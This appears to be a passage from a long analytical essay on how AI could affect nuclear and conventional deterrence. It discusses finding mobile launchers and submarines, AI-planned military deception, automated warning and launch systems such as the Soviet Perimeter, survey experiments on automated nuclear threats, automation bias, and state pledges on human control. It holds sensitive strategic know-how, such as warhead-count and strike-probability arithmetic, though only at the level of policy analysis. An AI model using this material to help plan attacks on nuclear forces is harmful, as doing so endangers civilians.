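With a 30-minute delay, covering 100 launchers would take about 4,500 warheads. New START, the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. A land-based missile takes nearly 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and any time the attacker spends on decisions would add to the delay. Pimpale (2026) says in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a missile fired on a low trajectory from a nearby submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes.

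The area the attacker must cover grows with the square of both time and speed, so launchers driving at 60 kilometres an hour instead of 40 would force the attacker to use more than twice as many warheads. Winter-Levy lists faster driving among several simple countermeasures, although it would make accidents more likely.

In one respect, the table overstates how hard it is to hit a launcher, because trucks of this size mostly stay on roads. If software could use maps and past movements to rule out nine-tenths of the area, an attacker would need 4 or 5 warheads instead of 45. If satellites also followed each launcher continuously and sent corrections to a missile in flight, the delay would hardly matter. Horowitz thinks this places a lot of faith in uncertain technologies. But his point about delay applies mainly to satellites that pass over now and then, and it would be much weaker if continuous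 tracking worked.

Submarines move more slowly. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a submarine within 3.6 kilometres (2.25 miles). A submarine moving quietly at 9 kilometres an hour would need 24 minutes to travel that far. An attacker who knew where a submarine was might therefore need only one or two weapons, so almost all of the difficulty lies in finding and tracking it.

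### How many weapons survive

Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt is independent. On average, 5 launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives rises to about 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one.

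These figures have to cover every step of an attack. If there are five steps and each works 99 percent of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher only about 95 percent of the time.

Independence is a poor assumption, however, because the attacker would use the same satellites and software to search for every launcher. If a new kind of camouflage net hides one launcher from the software, it probably hides the others too. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the software works as designed, which gives the attacker a 0.99 probability of destroying each launcher. There is a 10 percent chance that the defender has found a net that defeats the software, which lowers that probability to 0.59. The overall probability is still 0.95, so an average of 5 launchers still survive. But the chance that none survive is now about 33 percent instead of 0.6 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance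 that about 41 survive.

Shared failures therefore make both a perfect strike and a disaster more likely than the simple calculation suggests. The attacker would badly want to know whether that 10 percent should be 1 percent or 30 percent. But as Lalwani and Winter-Levy emphasise, nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real targets. To be 95 percent confident that a system misses fewer than one launcher in 100, an attacker would need about 300 independent trials without a miss. It could practise finding a rival's launchers in peacetime, but it might never learn which ones it had overlooked, and the rival could save its best nets for a war.

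Analysts disagree about how much a few surviving weapons matter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an "optimistic" view, in which even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small probability of retaliation is frightening enough. Supporters of damage limitation answer that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the inequality, the optimists are right as long as S, the value of not attacking, is tolerable. A leader who thinks a nuclear war is about to start anyway has a very low S, and might attack to reduce the damage without expecting to escape it. Submarines make the damage harder to reduce because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

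### Pimpale's cost argument

Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today. An attacker would have to meet six requirements at once:

- prevent launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors report an incoming attack, before any weapon has landed
- find and destroy the submarines
- find and destroy the mobile launchers
- destroy the missile silos
- shoot down any missiles that survive
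- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons

Pimpale's central claim is that cost, not physics, has put effective missile defenses and the means of finding hidden nuclear forces out of reach. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side that wants to retaliate can always afford to add missiles faster than the attacker can add interceptors. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, a country with a large lead might build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, which would give the attacker the advantage. That example assumes interceptors become a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale's forecast for the mid-2030s is only about a tenfold cut in military costs, which would leave an interceptor costing as much as the missile it stops. He thinks the same savings would pay for radar satellites to find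 launchers, underwater drones to follow submarines, and missiles accurate enough to use small warheads. With these, he estimates, a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller saving. He examines two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration and sales take 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making and launching the product. If AI reduced the first two categories to nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of production costs. Pimpale answers that components are expensive for the same reason as rockets. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's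 orientation, can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. His argument is reasonable for parts with high design and testing costs, but it applies much less to welding, fuel and launch work.

The interceptor example also depends on accuracy and decoys. Pimpale puts the current American system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. If misses are independent, stopping one warhead with 99 percent confidence takes six interceptors, so the system can reliably stop about seven warheads. At the example's price of $100,000 each, six interceptors would cost $600,000, still less than a $1 million missile. But if the missile released one convincing decoy, the attacker would need twelve interceptors, at $1.2 million. A decoy that cost less than $200,000 would return the cost advantage to the retaliating side.

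The best cost estimate for tracking mobile launchers comes from MacDonald's *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis that simulated radar satellites searching for launchers and then modelled attacks on what they found. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, which would cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. MacDonald also found that the defender could defeat the system with measures that were cheap or already available, and concluded that it was unlikely to threaten the survival of mobile missiles. If Pimpale is right about costs, the satellites might become ten times cheaper, but their radar would still not penetrate metal mesh.

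Pimpale himself expects a defender to be able to put up mesh and deploy decoys within a few months, and he bases his case on the periods before and after these defenses are in place. Before, launchers would be exposed, especially if the attacker had built its satellites in secret. He suggests that the United States might hide radar functions in Starlink communications satellites. After, the attacker could use lasers to detect exhaust gases drifting out through the mesh, so the defender would have to seal the tunnels or switch to electric trucks. Each step would add to the defender's costs and tie the launchers to a fixed network.

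A tunnel network also gives the attacker a fixed target. Pimpale imagines a few hundred miles of covered road on government land. If the network is 300 miles long and each warhead destroys everything within 3 kilometres, as in the earlier example, about 80 warheads would cover all of it, however many launchers were inside. The defender would be safer spreading shelters and decoys across a much larger area.

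### Deception and the limits of data fusion

AI can also help the side that is hiding its forces. In *Military Deception*, RAND Corporation researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) proposed "fog of war machines", software that plans deception automatically. They had in mind techniques like the generative adversarial network, in which one program makes fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. A military could use this to produce false radar or radio signatures. The hider would have an advantage because it has complete data on its own forces, while the finder has to learn from partial data that the hider may have falsified.

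RAND developed the idea in a 2026 study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the study describes AI that would direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic, time movements to avoid satellites, and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. Geist co-wrote the study with Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, so the two works should not count as independent support for each other.

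The study also argues that fusing sensor data is computationally hard. To track vehicles, software has to decide which detections show the same vehicle. If ten similar trucks appear in two satellite passes, there are about 3.6 million ways to match them, but standard methods find the best match quickly. If they appear in three passes, there are about 13 trillion ways, and the general problem becomes NP-hard. No known method guarantees the best answer to such problems without the time required growing explosively as objects are added, and most experts believe none exists.

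This protects launchers less than it may seem to, because NP-hardness concerns worst cases and exact answers. People routinely solve many NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, well enough for practical use. Tracking software can rule out impossible matches, such as two sightings of a truck 200 kilometres apart within ten minutes, and matching sightings of a single launcher on an empty road is easy. The problem becomes seriously difficult when many similar vehicles travel close together and satellites see them only occasionally, and a defender with enough decoys can create those conditions. Geist and Blumenthal add that software has to use approximations when the exact problem is too hard, and that a clever hider might learn to exploit the resulting errors.

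The RAND study also makes a simpler point, which seems stronger to me than the one about computation. No software, however intelligent, can analyse information it does not have. If a launcher is under a cover that no available sensor can penetrate, and a convincing decoy drives away from the same garage, the finder's data may be equally consistent with the launcher staying and with it leaving.

Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that the Chinese military already teaches troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that software misidentifies them. This shows that China takes deceiving AI seriously, but not that the methods would work against American satellites. An article in War on the Rocks argues, by contrast, that the larger military organisation around an AI system can make up for some of its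 weaknesses. For example, a human agent near a missile base might notice that a supposed launcher is too light to leave deep tracks. Decoys also need drivers, fuel and maintenance to behave like launchers, which limits how many a defender can field.

Even good deception does not protect the defender from a warhead that lands in the right place. Geist and Blumenthal expect deception to make both sides less sure of the military balance, which would discourage a careful attacker but could also make everyone more nervous.

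### What exists now and who gains later

The table compares the position today with Pimpale's forecasts, which assume that either the United States or China gains a large lead in AI.

| | Now | Pimpale's forecast for the 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Radar coverage of roads | A satellite passes about every 30 minutes | Continuous coverage of a whole country |
| Submarines at sea | No country can find all of another's | A system that finds most or all of them, 2 to 4 years after a country with a sufficient lead sets out to build it |
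| American missile defence | 44 interceptors | Thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in space |

Radar coverage is the most likely of these to arrive on time. Pimpale says that countries could build it without any lead in AI, and that the United States plans its first launches for 2028. His forecast for submarines is much less certain. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years. Pimpale also cites Stefanick and says he may be right, but thinks a large AI lead could help one side far more than the other. AI already does much of the programming at leading AI companies, so the software in Pimpale's forecast could arrive early, but he expects building and launching the satellites to take at least a year or two.

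Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress produces military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. Pimpale thinks a new class of submarine would take five to seven years even with very capable AI, so a breakthrough in submarine detection could leave a country exposed for some time. The country could respond sooner by sending more submarines to sea, changing their patrols or playing recorded submarine noise from decoys. A country hiding mobile launchers can react in months if it knows that it needs to.

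Nuclear forces are easier to find when a country has few submarines at sea, small patrol areas and launchers still in their garrisons. Mountains, access to the open ocean and plenty of ordinary trucks on the roads make them easier to hide. Fetter and Sankaran point out that cheap satellites also help the side that wants to retaliate. A state could replace its few large communication and warning satellites with hundreds of small ones, which would be much harder for an attacker to destroy.

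The most dangerous breakthrough might be one that outsiders cannot see. A rival would notice thousands of new ocean sensors or a new constellation of radar satellites and have time to respond, but Winter-Levy warns that a sudden improvement in software that analyses existing satellite images and signals could be almost invisible. The attacker's leaders might hesitate to trust the software, and they would still need time to test it and revise their war plans, but the defender could not count on that delay. The defender might disperse its launchers earlier, drive them faster, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Winter-Levy notes that each of these steps would raise the risk of an accident.

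## Automated warning and launch, and the credibility of nuclear threats

If a state fears that a rival could find its missiles, it can try to hide them better, plan to fire them before the rival's warheads land, or arrange for retaliation to go ahead even if an attack kills its leaders. The last two options put pressure on nuclear command and control, because a person or a machine has to judge very quickly whether an attack is real.

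### Where AI could enter nuclear command and control

Computers have handled parts of nuclear warning and launch since the 1960s. In the United States, as Horowitz describes, a person had to activate the Emergency Action Message system, which then automatically passed the launch order to commanders in the field. That system did not use machine learning, which could now be added at any of six points in the process.

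| Task | What AI might do | What an error could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | Recognise a missile's heat or radar track sooner | A false alarm or a missed attack |
| Fusing warning data | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one estimate | A single flaw that distorts all the evidence at once |
| Advising leaders | Summarise the situation and compare responses | A list of options without the best one |
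| Planning strikes | Match weapons to targets and update the plan as targets move | A strike larger than the leader intended |
| Transmitting orders | Route messages around damaged networks and spot intruders | An order that arrives late, or a forged one |
| Launching | Fire when sensor readings meet preset conditions | A nuclear war that nobody chose |

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study, that most discussion of AI in nuclear forces concerns warning, targeting and advice to leaders. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, adds maintenance, where software can predict which parts will fail. Maintenance seems a much safer place to start, because an engineer can inspect the part before acting on the prediction.

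Outsiders can't see how far any state has integrated AI into its nuclear forces, and published accounts differ. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control (*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Arms Control Today, 2026). Scharre and Depp think nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which cares more about planning, intelligence analysis and office work (*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, 2026). They do see some progress with AI that protects nuclear command networks from hackers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* denies that militaries are adopting AI for nuclear decisions at all.

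Part of this disagreement is about where a nuclear decision begins. War on the Rocks reports that General Cotton of Strategic Command has spoken of using AI to automate data collection and share data faster. Such software could determine what a president sees in the few minutes before deciding, even though it would not make the decision itself.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening or miss one that is. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Software that raises the alarm whenever it estimates a 10 percent chance of an attack will miss few attacks, but it will also react to rocket tests, odd reflections and faulty circuits. With a threshold of 99 percent, the alarm may come too late. Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a precise, stealthy first strike could push states to automate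 faster. Presumably it would also push them to set a lower threshold.

Machine learning is hard to apply to nuclear warning because it learns from examples, and nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack. Horowitz concludes that developers would have to train warning software on simulated data. Real missile tests and space launches show what one rocket looks like, but not what hundreds of missiles would look like while the attacker was jamming radars and blinding satellites. Developers would have to guess what that looks like, and if they tested the software on attacks from the simulator used to train it, a high score would mostly show that it had learned their guesses.

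Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system checks its sensors once an hour and detects 99.9 percent of attacks, and a real attack comes once a century on average. A century has about 876,000 hours, and in nearly all of them there is no attack, so any alarm would be false.

| Chance of a false alarm in any hour | False alarms per century | Share of alarms that are real |
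|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 876 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.09 | 92% |

The middle system correctly reports no attack in 99.999 percent of quiet hours, but nine of its ten alarms are still false. If a radar wrongly confirmed only one in a hundred of the satellite's false alarms and almost always confirmed real attacks, about 92 percent of the confirmed alarms would be real. This assumes that the two sensors fail for different reasons. If one AI model interpreted the data from both, a flaw in the model could cause both a false alarm and a false confirmation.

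The share of alarms that are real also depends on the political situation. If the chance of an attack during a tense week is 1 percent, an alarm from the middle system, with no second sensor, would be real about 86 percent of the time. But a crisis also brings more flights, exercises and jamming. If these made false alarms ten times as common, the share would fall to 37 percent. An officer or a president therefore can't tell how reliable an alarm is from the machine's accuracy score alone.

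That score would also be hard to establish. To be 95 percent confident that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 hours, engineers would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a false alarm. They could save time by replaying old sensor recordings, but those would not include new missiles or new kinds of jamming. They could never use real attacks to measure how often the system misses one.

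### The 1983 alarm and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko wrongly indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. If he had passed on the alarm, Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation, although nobody knows whether they would have believed it.

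People often tell this story as an argument for keeping humans involved. The argument is good, but Petrov helped only because he was willing to disbelieve the computer. An officer who repeats whatever is on the screen adds delay but no safety. Oko did not use machine learning, and Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position, with a more impressive system, would be less likely to suspect an error.

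Some experimental evidence supports that worry. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and to stop looking for its errors. On a monitoring task, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged, and they followed its wrong advice even when other, fully accurate indicators contradicted it. Better software could make this problem worse by making false alarms rarer. If they came once in ten years, most officers would never have dealt with one.

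The Soviet Union also built a system to make sure that it could retaliate after losing its leaders. Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", worked in steps, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*:

- Someone had to activate it.
- It monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
- After detecting one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
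- If the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

The Soviet Perimeter system was only partly automatic, because an official still had to decide whether to launch. Accounts differ on how it worked and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It may still be active in some form.

Perimeter is less frightening in one respect than a machine that launches on warning, because it responds to nuclear explosions, which are harder to mistake than a distant missile. It might even have made Soviet leaders more patient, since a leader who expects retaliation to follow his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful alarm. But a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure could still have misled one official in a bunker about what had happened.

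### Why automation might make a threat more believable

Nuclear threats over smaller stakes, such as an ally's territory, are hard to believe because the leader making them can always back down. An adversary that expects the leader to back down estimates that r, the chance of punishment, is close to zero.

Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Leaders can do something similar, though imperfectly, by making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon or by giving junior officers the authority to launch. With either method, a human still has to choose to fire. A computer takes no account of whether firing would be suicidal unless someone has programmed it to.

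However, automation that removes a leader's chance to back down also removes the chance to correct a mistake. This matters for deterrence as well as for safety, as the inequality shows. In the running example, an attack is worth 52 to the adversary before any punishment, and waiting is worth 10. Suppose nuclear retaliation would reduce the value of attacking by 10,000, and the adversary believes there is a 0.3 percent chance that a human leader would retaliate. The attack is then worth 22, more than waiting, so the adversary attacks. An automated system that raised the chance to 1 percent would lower the value of attacking to −48.

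But the system might also fire when the adversary has done nothing. If the chance of that is 0.1 percent, the value of waiting falls from 10 to 0, and the adversary still waits. At 0.7 percent, waiting is worth −60 and attacking becomes the better choice, so an unreliable system can fail to deter even when its threat is perfectly credible. Automation strengthens deterrence only if it raises the chance of punishment after an attack by more than it raises the chance after restraint.

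A few writers accept the risk for defensive purposes. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States build its own Dead Hand, partly because faster and stealthier weapons leave less time to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz focused more on whether an aggressor could use automation to deter others from helping its victim.

### The experiments on British voters and legislators

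Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm in both versions that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiment three times.

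| | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and size | September 2023, 800 people | February 2024, about 1,060 people | October 2024, 117 people |
| What each person read | One version | One version, with softer wording | Both versions, in random order |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher with automation | Over 13 points higher | About 39% either way |
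| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Expected risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher | No significant difference |

The softer wording removed a sentence telling people that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In the first sample, 20 percent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the non-automated one. But 42 to 47 percent supported defying Putin, whichever version they read. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia, or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. The researchers suggest that a nuclear threat of either kind pushed those answers close to their limits.

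The legislators' answers are the most important and the hardest to interpret. They were more willing to back down from the automated threat, but they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The legislators may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the other side's decision-maker, or they may have thought voters would more readily excuse backing down from an unprecedented machine. The study tested neither explanation. The 9-point effect is also a net shift of only about ten of the 117 legislators, and because each of them read both versions, some may have noticed the difference and felt they ought to respond to it.

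Taken literally, the automated version of the threat describes a launch that is almost certain once NATO crosses the line. Legislators still put the chance at 39 percent, which suggests that many did not believe the machine would really fire, or that Putin would let it. In the experiment's scenario, intelligence agencies vouched for the system, which real agencies might be unable to do. So the results probably show the effect of automation under favourable conditions, on people answering a survey with nothing at stake. This is decent evidence that automation can make a threat somewhat more frightening, but it is a weak guide to what a cabinet would do.

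*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, by Schwartz and Horowitz (August 2026), returns to the problem of how a state could prove that its launch system is automated. A state will not hand over the system's source code, since the enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automation frightens people, a state can gain by pretending to have it. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim to have automated would be easier to believe from a leader who was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his own army. Leaders caught bluffing would have more trouble being believed the next time. The paper also argues that a reasonable chance that the system exists may be enough to make the target consider backing down.

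Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and oppose building automated launch systems. They recommend strengthening second-strike forces, threatening sanctions against any state caught automating launch, and rehearsing responses to an automated threat. They also suggest that fear of accidents could help a coercer by making the target back down. That works only if the coercer would then switch the system off, which the survey left open, and this is partly why rehearsal matters. If the system would stay on regardless, backing down gives up Estonia and leaves much of the danger in place.

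### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Whether states would take such risks depends partly on how much they trust the technology. Horowitz proposes that trust develops in three stages. At first, people expect more from a technology than it can deliver, and automation bias is most dangerous. Accidents and disappointments then produce a "trust gap", in which people underestimate the technology. With experience, their beliefs come to match its performance, a stage he calls calibration.

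Horowitz's example of a trust gap is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature. The delay in adopting the newer rifles probably made their army somewhat less effective. In nuclear warning, distrust could lead a state to reject software that would have caught a false alarm. Horowitz adds that a little too much distrust may be useful there, as a hedge against automation bias. He expects the greatest danger when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy an algorithm that still has serious reliability problems.

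Some evidence supports the first stage. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying objects with or without AI advice. Horowitz reports that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence, and that greater knowledge reduced it. The participants were members of the public, and trained warning officers may behave differently. The three-stage curve itself is a sketch, not based on measurements, and Horowitz says some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype.

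I doubt that nuclear warning crews would reach the third stage in the way the model describes. Calibration needs feedback, and a crew may see false alarms but will probably never see a real attack. Crews may learn to distrust the system after several false alarms, or to trust it after years without one, but in neither case would they learn how the software would perform in a war. Frequent updates would make this worse, because experience with one version of the software might not apply to the next. Horowitz recommends training and education, which could help if exercises included many convincing machine errors.

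### Confidence in a second strike

Horowitz mainly argues that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces. Such states gain little from a faster but less reliable system. A state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack has more reason to risk using one.

Some public evidence fits the claim. American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions, and the US Air Force decided to keep a crew aboard its B-21 bomber. Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States, has announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon, though outsiders dispute how close it is to deployment. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than most states will. If AI made mobile launchers easier to track, more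 states might be tempted too.

Other cases fit the claim less well. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter, but it feared that an attack would kill the people who could order their use. Confidence in the weapons and confidence in the chain of command therefore have to be separate parts of the claim. The United States has submarines that no rival can reliably find, yet it keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning. A government with a secure second strike doesn't need to launch quickly, but it may still keep the option to do so.

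The type of government may also matter. AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to delegate big decisions, and points out that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. But Horowitz thinks autocrats may like automation because they distrust their soldiers. Both could be right, since an autocrat might refuse to let a machine decide whether to go to war but still want one that carries out his order without needing an officer's agreement.

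### Whether faster warning would buy time

Horowitz also sets out a reasonable counterargument. If AI recognises an attack sooner, leaders have longer to think, so a state that rejects AI out of caution may be giving up some safety.

The benefit of using AI to confirm an attack faster depends on the missile's flight time. Suppose it takes 6 minutes to confirm an attack, 4 to bring the leaders together, and 5 to transmit and carry out an order. If the missile flies for 30 minutes, the leaders have 15 minutes to decide. AI that cut confirmation to 1 minute would give them 20, and they could use the extra time to wait for radars to check what the satellites had detected. If a missile fired from a nearby submarine arrives in 10 minutes, the leaders have no time to decide in either case, because the steps take 15 minutes without AI and 10 with it.

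India and Pakistan have even less time. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as an incentive for Pakistan to add AI. But faster analysis would not have settled the matter, because a missile's flight path does not reveal what kind of warhead it carries. Faster warning may therefore help India and Pakistan less than other states, even though they have the most reason to want it.

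Leaders also have to use the extra time to think. Officers who distrust an early AI alert will wait for the old sensors to confirm it and gain nothing, while officers who trust it completely may start preparing a launch five minutes sooner. The argument works best when officers take the alert seriously enough to start checking it but don't trust it completely. This is roughly what Horowitz means by calibration, and of the three levels of trust, it seems the least likely to develop through experience with nuclear warning.

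AI might also help leaders use the minutes they have. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that decision-support software could let a president compare the military effects and civilian deaths of different responses much more carefully than is possible today. Kimball fears that commanders under pressure would choose from a list of options written by a machine that left out more creative solutions. Both outcomes are plausible, and much would depend on whether the software included waiting as an option. A state with a secure second strike can always wait, which gives it more time than any improvement in detection would.

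### What nuclear states have pledged

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had publicly agreed to this with the United States. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects this and later statements, several of them from reports to conferences on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

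| State | Main statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use, "in all cases" |
| Britain and France | Working paper with the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Biden–Xi statement, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; the white paper adds human control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
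| Russia | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Statement to the United Nations | Supports human control of decisions on use and urges other nuclear states to endorse it |

The Association lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea. Russia's statement is vaguer than most, and Russia has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition.

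None of these statements is a treaty. The NPT conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments find it easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves but have not formally committed to renouncing such machines. Horowitz directs Perry World House, so its view is not independent of his. But Kimball also calls the principle necessary but insufficient. He wants a binding agreement and automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps toward nuclear escalation.

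The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention warning, so a state could automate everything up to the moment of decision and still comply. The American, British and French wording is broader because it also covers actions critical to "informing" the decision, but these governments have not said which actions they consider critical.

They also haven't said what the human must be able to do. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets, while a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop an automated action. Neither term means that the human has enough time, independent information or a real option to refuse. A president with two minutes to decide, one AI-written summary and a recommended response would count as in the loop, as would the official in Perimeter's bunker.

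Negotiators could borrow from the talks on autonomous conventional weapons. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 United Nations report on those talks, which lists abilities that states think human operators need, such as exercising judgement, changing the mission and switching the system off. A comparable rule for nuclear warning might require that an officer see the raw sensor data, or that data from at least one sensor reach the leadership without passing through the same AI model as the rest.

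Verification would be very difficult, as Schwartz and Horowitz concede, because inspectors would have to examine some of a state's most secret software. A pledge could still discourage the coercive use of automation, since a leader who wants to frighten others with an automatic launch system has to tell them about it, which would publicly break the pledge. It would do much less to stop a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike from building such a system in secret.

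## AI and the deterrence of conventional attack

Because conventional deterrence rests mainly on denying a quick victory, the length of the war an attacker expects can matter as much as its chance of winning. In the running example, an attacker that expects a short war and no punishment should attack if it thinks its chance of success is above about 44 percent. If it instead expects a long war, with losses of 40 if it wins and 150 if it is defeated, it should attack only if it thinks that chance is above 76 percent. A defender can therefore deter an attacker that expects to win, if the attacker also expects the war to be long.

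### How AI could help attackers and defenders

Faster targeting helps whichever side can catch the other in the open, and an advancing army has to leave cover, use roads and bring its fuel behind it. If an armoured column spends three hours crossing open country, an artillery battery that needs 20 minutes to find and hit each target can attack it nine times. A battery that needs five minutes can attack it 36 times, if it has enough shells. The attacker probably benefits most from faster targeting in the first hours of a war, when it is hunting air-defence batteries that move after firing. Neither side needs much AI to hit runways and bridges, because their locations are already known.

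AI can also keep weapons working under jamming. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, noted that human pilots flew most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control, so both sides turned to jamming the radio link. A drone that recognises its target and steers itself can finish the attack after the link fails. Both armies also avoid radio jamming without AI by controlling drones through a long trailing fibre-optic cable, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

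Jamming also cuts units off from their headquarters. According to ScienceBlog, Heitzenrater and colleagues expect armed forces to keep using mission command, in which senior leaders set an objective and local units decide how to reach it. AI would make both levels more capable, but units at the front would still know things that headquarters does not. An army that lets junior officers act on what their own sensors show should therefore cope better with losing contact than one that keeps its best software at headquarters.

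Better logistics could keep fuel moving behind a fast advance or help a defender hold out longer. But it may do little to deter anyone, because a rival that can count tanks can't easily see that they break down less often.

### Precise mass

Precise mass, a term Horowitz coined, means large numbers of cheap weapons with accuracy once found only in expensive ones. Armies used to choose between many inaccurate shells and a few accurate missiles. Commercial cameras, phone networks and autopilot software have reduced that trade-off.

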